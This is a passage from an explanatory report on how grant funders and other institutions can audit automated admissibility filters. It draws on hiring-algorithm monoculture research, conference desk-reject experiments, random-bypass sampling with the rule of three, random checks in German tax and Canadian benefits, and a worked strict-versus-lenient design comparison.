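Newman-Griffis and colleagues advise funders to document each update so that past decisions remain interpretable. If a version later turns out to have misread a certain kind of scan, the funder can also use this record to find the affected applicants and reopen their cases.

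### Different systems at different institutions

Institutions that use different systems are less likely to all exclude the same people. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines real applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and the vendor's models used the results to decide whether to recommend them. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, which was more than chance would predict.

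In a simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough. Very few people were assessed by exactly the same model at two employers, so giving each employer its own model wasn't enough to make the decisions independent. The vendor reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, and different models often weighted them similarly.

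A small funder may not be able to afford a separate system, and a less accurate one might exclude more good applicants overall. Funders that share a system could get some of the benefit of separate ones for less money if one of them kept a human check. They could also share corrections, so that an applicant who has shown one funder that a scan is readable doesn't have to convince the other four.

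### Pass rates by group

An institution that monitors pass rates can see that a check is stopping one group more often, but only if it looks at each competition separately. Across all the pymetrics applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The rate for Black applicants was therefore 90% of the rate for white applicants, and US regulators may look for discrimination when that ratio is below 80%.

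When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, about 11% of the positions with enough data fell below that threshold for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. Those positions received about a quarter of the applications from Black applicants.

An average across calls can hide this. Suppose a funder runs two calls, each with 100 applicants from large universities and 100 from small ones. In one call, 90% of the large-university applicants and 60% of the small-university applicants pass the check. In the other, the figures are reversed. Both groups pass 75% of the time overall, though each does much worse than the other in one of the calls.

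Splitting the data also leaves fewer people in each group. The researchers had to leave out groups of fewer than 30 applicants for a position, and about 60% of all applicants had no race on record. Even a clear gap between groups doesn't show whether the software made mistakes or one group sent more incomplete forms.

Comparing approval and refusal rates with those from earlier years helps show whether they changed once automated sorting began. For the work-permit model, IRCC published data by group and compared the rates with those from two past seasons.

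### Random bypass

None of these measures reveals how many good cases a filter loses. A *random bypass* can, because the institution sends a random sample of failed cases to full review anyway. For a funder, it would work like this:

1. List every application that the filter would exclude, after any human rescue. A sample of only the doubtful ones would miss errors that the software made confidently.
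2. Before seeing any results, choose the sample size and decide what loss would be unacceptable.
3. Let a computer draw the sample. It can take a larger share of the cases the software was unsure about, as long as the funder allows for that when calculating the total.
4. Mix the sampled applications with the admitted ones, without marking them, and give them to reviewers who haven't seen them before.
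5. Give an award to any that win.
6. Multiply the success rate by the number of excluded applications to estimate the loss, and state the margin of error.
7. Repeat the exercise when the software, the criteria or the applicants change substantially.

The clearest example is a test of a filter run by people at IJCAI, an AI conference. In 2020, the conference's organisers marked 2,268 of 4,734 papers for rejection after a quick reading. They sent 100 of these, chosen at random, to full review under a different senior reviewer and area chair, and eight were accepted (Bessiere 2021, *Lessons learned from Summary Reject phase*).

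By comparison, full review accepted 583 of the papers that had passed the filter, or about 24%, so the quick reading was much better than chance. But 8% of 2,268 is about 180 papers, so the filter would have lost nearly a quarter of the papers that full review would have accepted. With a sample of 100, the true share of accepted papers lost could plausibly be anywhere from about one in eight to more than one in three.

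Bessiere read the reviews of the eight accepted papers and considered only two of the papers clearly good. Some of the others may have been accepted by luck, because full review is unreliable. When NeurIPS, another AI conference, sent some papers to two committees in 2014, the second rejected 49.5% of the papers that the first had accepted, according to NeurIPS (2021). NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 and found that a second committee would have accepted 14.9% of rejected papers.

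The luck of getting a generous committee matters if the organisers want to know whether the filter is losing good research. It matters less for measuring the filter's influence, because authors whose papers were filtered out lost the chance of a generous committee that other authors had.

NeurIPS changed its rules after a similar test. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), who chaired the 2021 programme, write that roughly 6% of the papers rejected without full review in 2020 would have been accepted if reviewed. Partly for that reason, they stopped rejecting papers on a quick judgement of quality, but still allowed rejection without review for breaking the page limit or other submission requirements. The remaining filter was close to a pure admissibility check.

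### How many cases to sample

A small sample can be falsely reassuring. Suppose a funder sends 50 failed applications to full review and none wins. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of no winners among *n* applications is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. With 50 applications, the true success rate could therefore be as high as about 6%.

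If a sample of 50 excluded applications contains no winners, the true rate of winners among all excluded applications could still be as high as about 6%. That shows little if only 5% of all applicants win, because the excluded applications could be just as good as the rest. A filter that excluded people at random would pass this test about 8% of the time. A sample of 300 with no winners lowers the upper limit to 1%.

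*Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a study of the heat that human activity releases in cities, used an AI model to help select earlier papers. An audit sampled 150 of the 2,343 records that the model had rejected in a second screening. The model had medium confidence in 60 of these rejections, and none of those 60 records was relevant. By the rule of three, up to 5% of medium-confidence rejections could still have been relevant.

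Nine of the 60 looked promising enough to need a closer reading, so the researchers reviewed all the remaining medium-confidence rejections and found 12 more papers to include. They accepted the high-confidence rejections after sampling 90 of them. Even if none of those 90 was relevant, about 3% of the others could have been.

A larger sample can require a lot of expert reviewing. If each full review takes three expert reports, 300 applications need 900 reports. The "la Caixa" Foundation planned to give each peer reviewer between five and 15 proposals in its 2026 call, so 900 reports would take at least 60 reviewers. The Foundation's filter removed only 76 proposals in 2025. At that rate, even if the Foundation sent every removed proposal to full review, it would need about four years to reach 300. If it retrained its models each year as planned, the sample would cover four different filters.

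A small funder can learn more by looking at scores as well as awards. If all 50 sampled applications score far below the funding line, that is much more reassuring than if ten just miss it. Newman-Griffis and colleagues also suggest a randomised trial that assigns some applications to AI-assisted prioritisation and others to a manual process. A trial needs more planning than a bypass, but it also measures the time saved.

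### When the full review isn't full

German tax law lets software issue an income tax assessment without anyone reading the return if the software finds no sign of risk. But the law also requires tax officials to examine a sufficient number of randomly chosen returns in full. These checks mainly find returns that the software wrongly let through, but an institution could use the same method to find cases that its filter wrongly excluded.

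Rhineland-Palatinate set the random share at 3% of returns and later cut it to 2%. The state's audit office, the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, looked at 488 of these randomly chosen assessments and found defects in 60% (*Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung*, 2020). Tax officials had examined them no more thoroughly than ordinary cases and had made further enquiries in only one in five. The tax authority replied that most of the cases predated new staff training.

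The authorities relied largely on this sample to evaluate and improve the software, so poor checking could have made the software look better than it was. The Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz recommended detailed instructions and sign-off by a second person. A funder has a similar problem if its reviewers can tell which applications the filter rejected and spend only ten minutes on each of them.

Canadian agencies also use random checks. For the work-permit model, IRCC draws a sample twice a week for full manual review. The Government of Canada says Employment Insurance agents spot-check claims where no change in benefits is expected. No institution seems to have published the results of randomly bypassing an AI admissibility check in normal use.

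### Fairness to people outside the sample

Suppose two researchers fail the same check for the same reason. The computer picks one for full review, and she wins a grant. The other is rejected and can fairly complain that the funder treated identical cases differently.

The funder can answer that both had an equal chance of selection, and that neither would have been reviewed without the bypass. This is a decent answer while the funder doesn't know whether the filter works, but a poor one if the sample shows that the filter rejects many good applications and the funder lets the other rejections stand. The funder should therefore promise in advance to reopen those rejections if the losses exceed the limit it set, which means keeping the files and perhaps reserving some money. It also needs extra money for sampled applications that win funding if it doesn't want them to displace applicants the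 filter admitted.

Random selection is harder to defend when exclusion does serious harm. A state shouldn't leave 900 people without health insurance so it can learn from the 100 it reviews. It could instead keep everyone covered during the test, though it would then pay for some people who don't qualify.

Some applicants who fail the admissibility check can't legally receive an award, for example because they work in a country the programme doesn't cover. Reviewing their proposals may show whether the rule excludes strong ones, but the funder should tell these applicants beforehand that they can't be funded.

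### One programme, two designs

The grant programme with 1,000 applications can use the same AI strictly or leniently. Either way, the AI flags 40 complete files and 100 that lack a document, and 5% of each group would win if reviewed with a complete file. A full review takes six hours of experts' time.

The strict version rejects all 140 applicants without giving reasons. It loses seven expected winners, five because of the document rule and two because of the AI's errors.

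In the lenient version, the programme tells each applicant which document seems to be missing and allows ten days to send it or point to it in the file. Of the 140 applicants, 126 do so, and staff spend ten minutes on each reply. Staff then spend 15 minutes on each of the other 14 files. Four of these are complete, but staff notice only three of them. The programme excludes the remaining 11 applicants, including the one whose complete file staff missed.

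| | Strict version | Lenient version |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants excluded | 140 | 11 |
| Expected wrongful exclusions | 7 | 0.55 |
| Office staff's time on the check | Almost none | About 25 hours |
| Experts' time on full reviews | 5,160 hours | 5,934 hours |

A clerk would need 167 hours to check all 1,000 files at ten minutes each, so the lenient version still saves about 85% of the checking time. Its main drawback is that experts must read 129 more applications, which takes 774 more hours. That is 120 hours for each additional winner it keeps, the same as the review time per award if the programme reviewed every application.

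A funder that can't spare those hours could keep the strict version and send a random 50 of the 140 rejected applications to full review. This would take 300 hours, cut the expected loss from 7 winners to 4.5, and have a better than 90% chance of finding at least one winner. The lenient version excludes only 11 people a round, too few to test this way because reaching a sample of 300 would take 28 rounds. However, it would rarely lose more than one winner per round.
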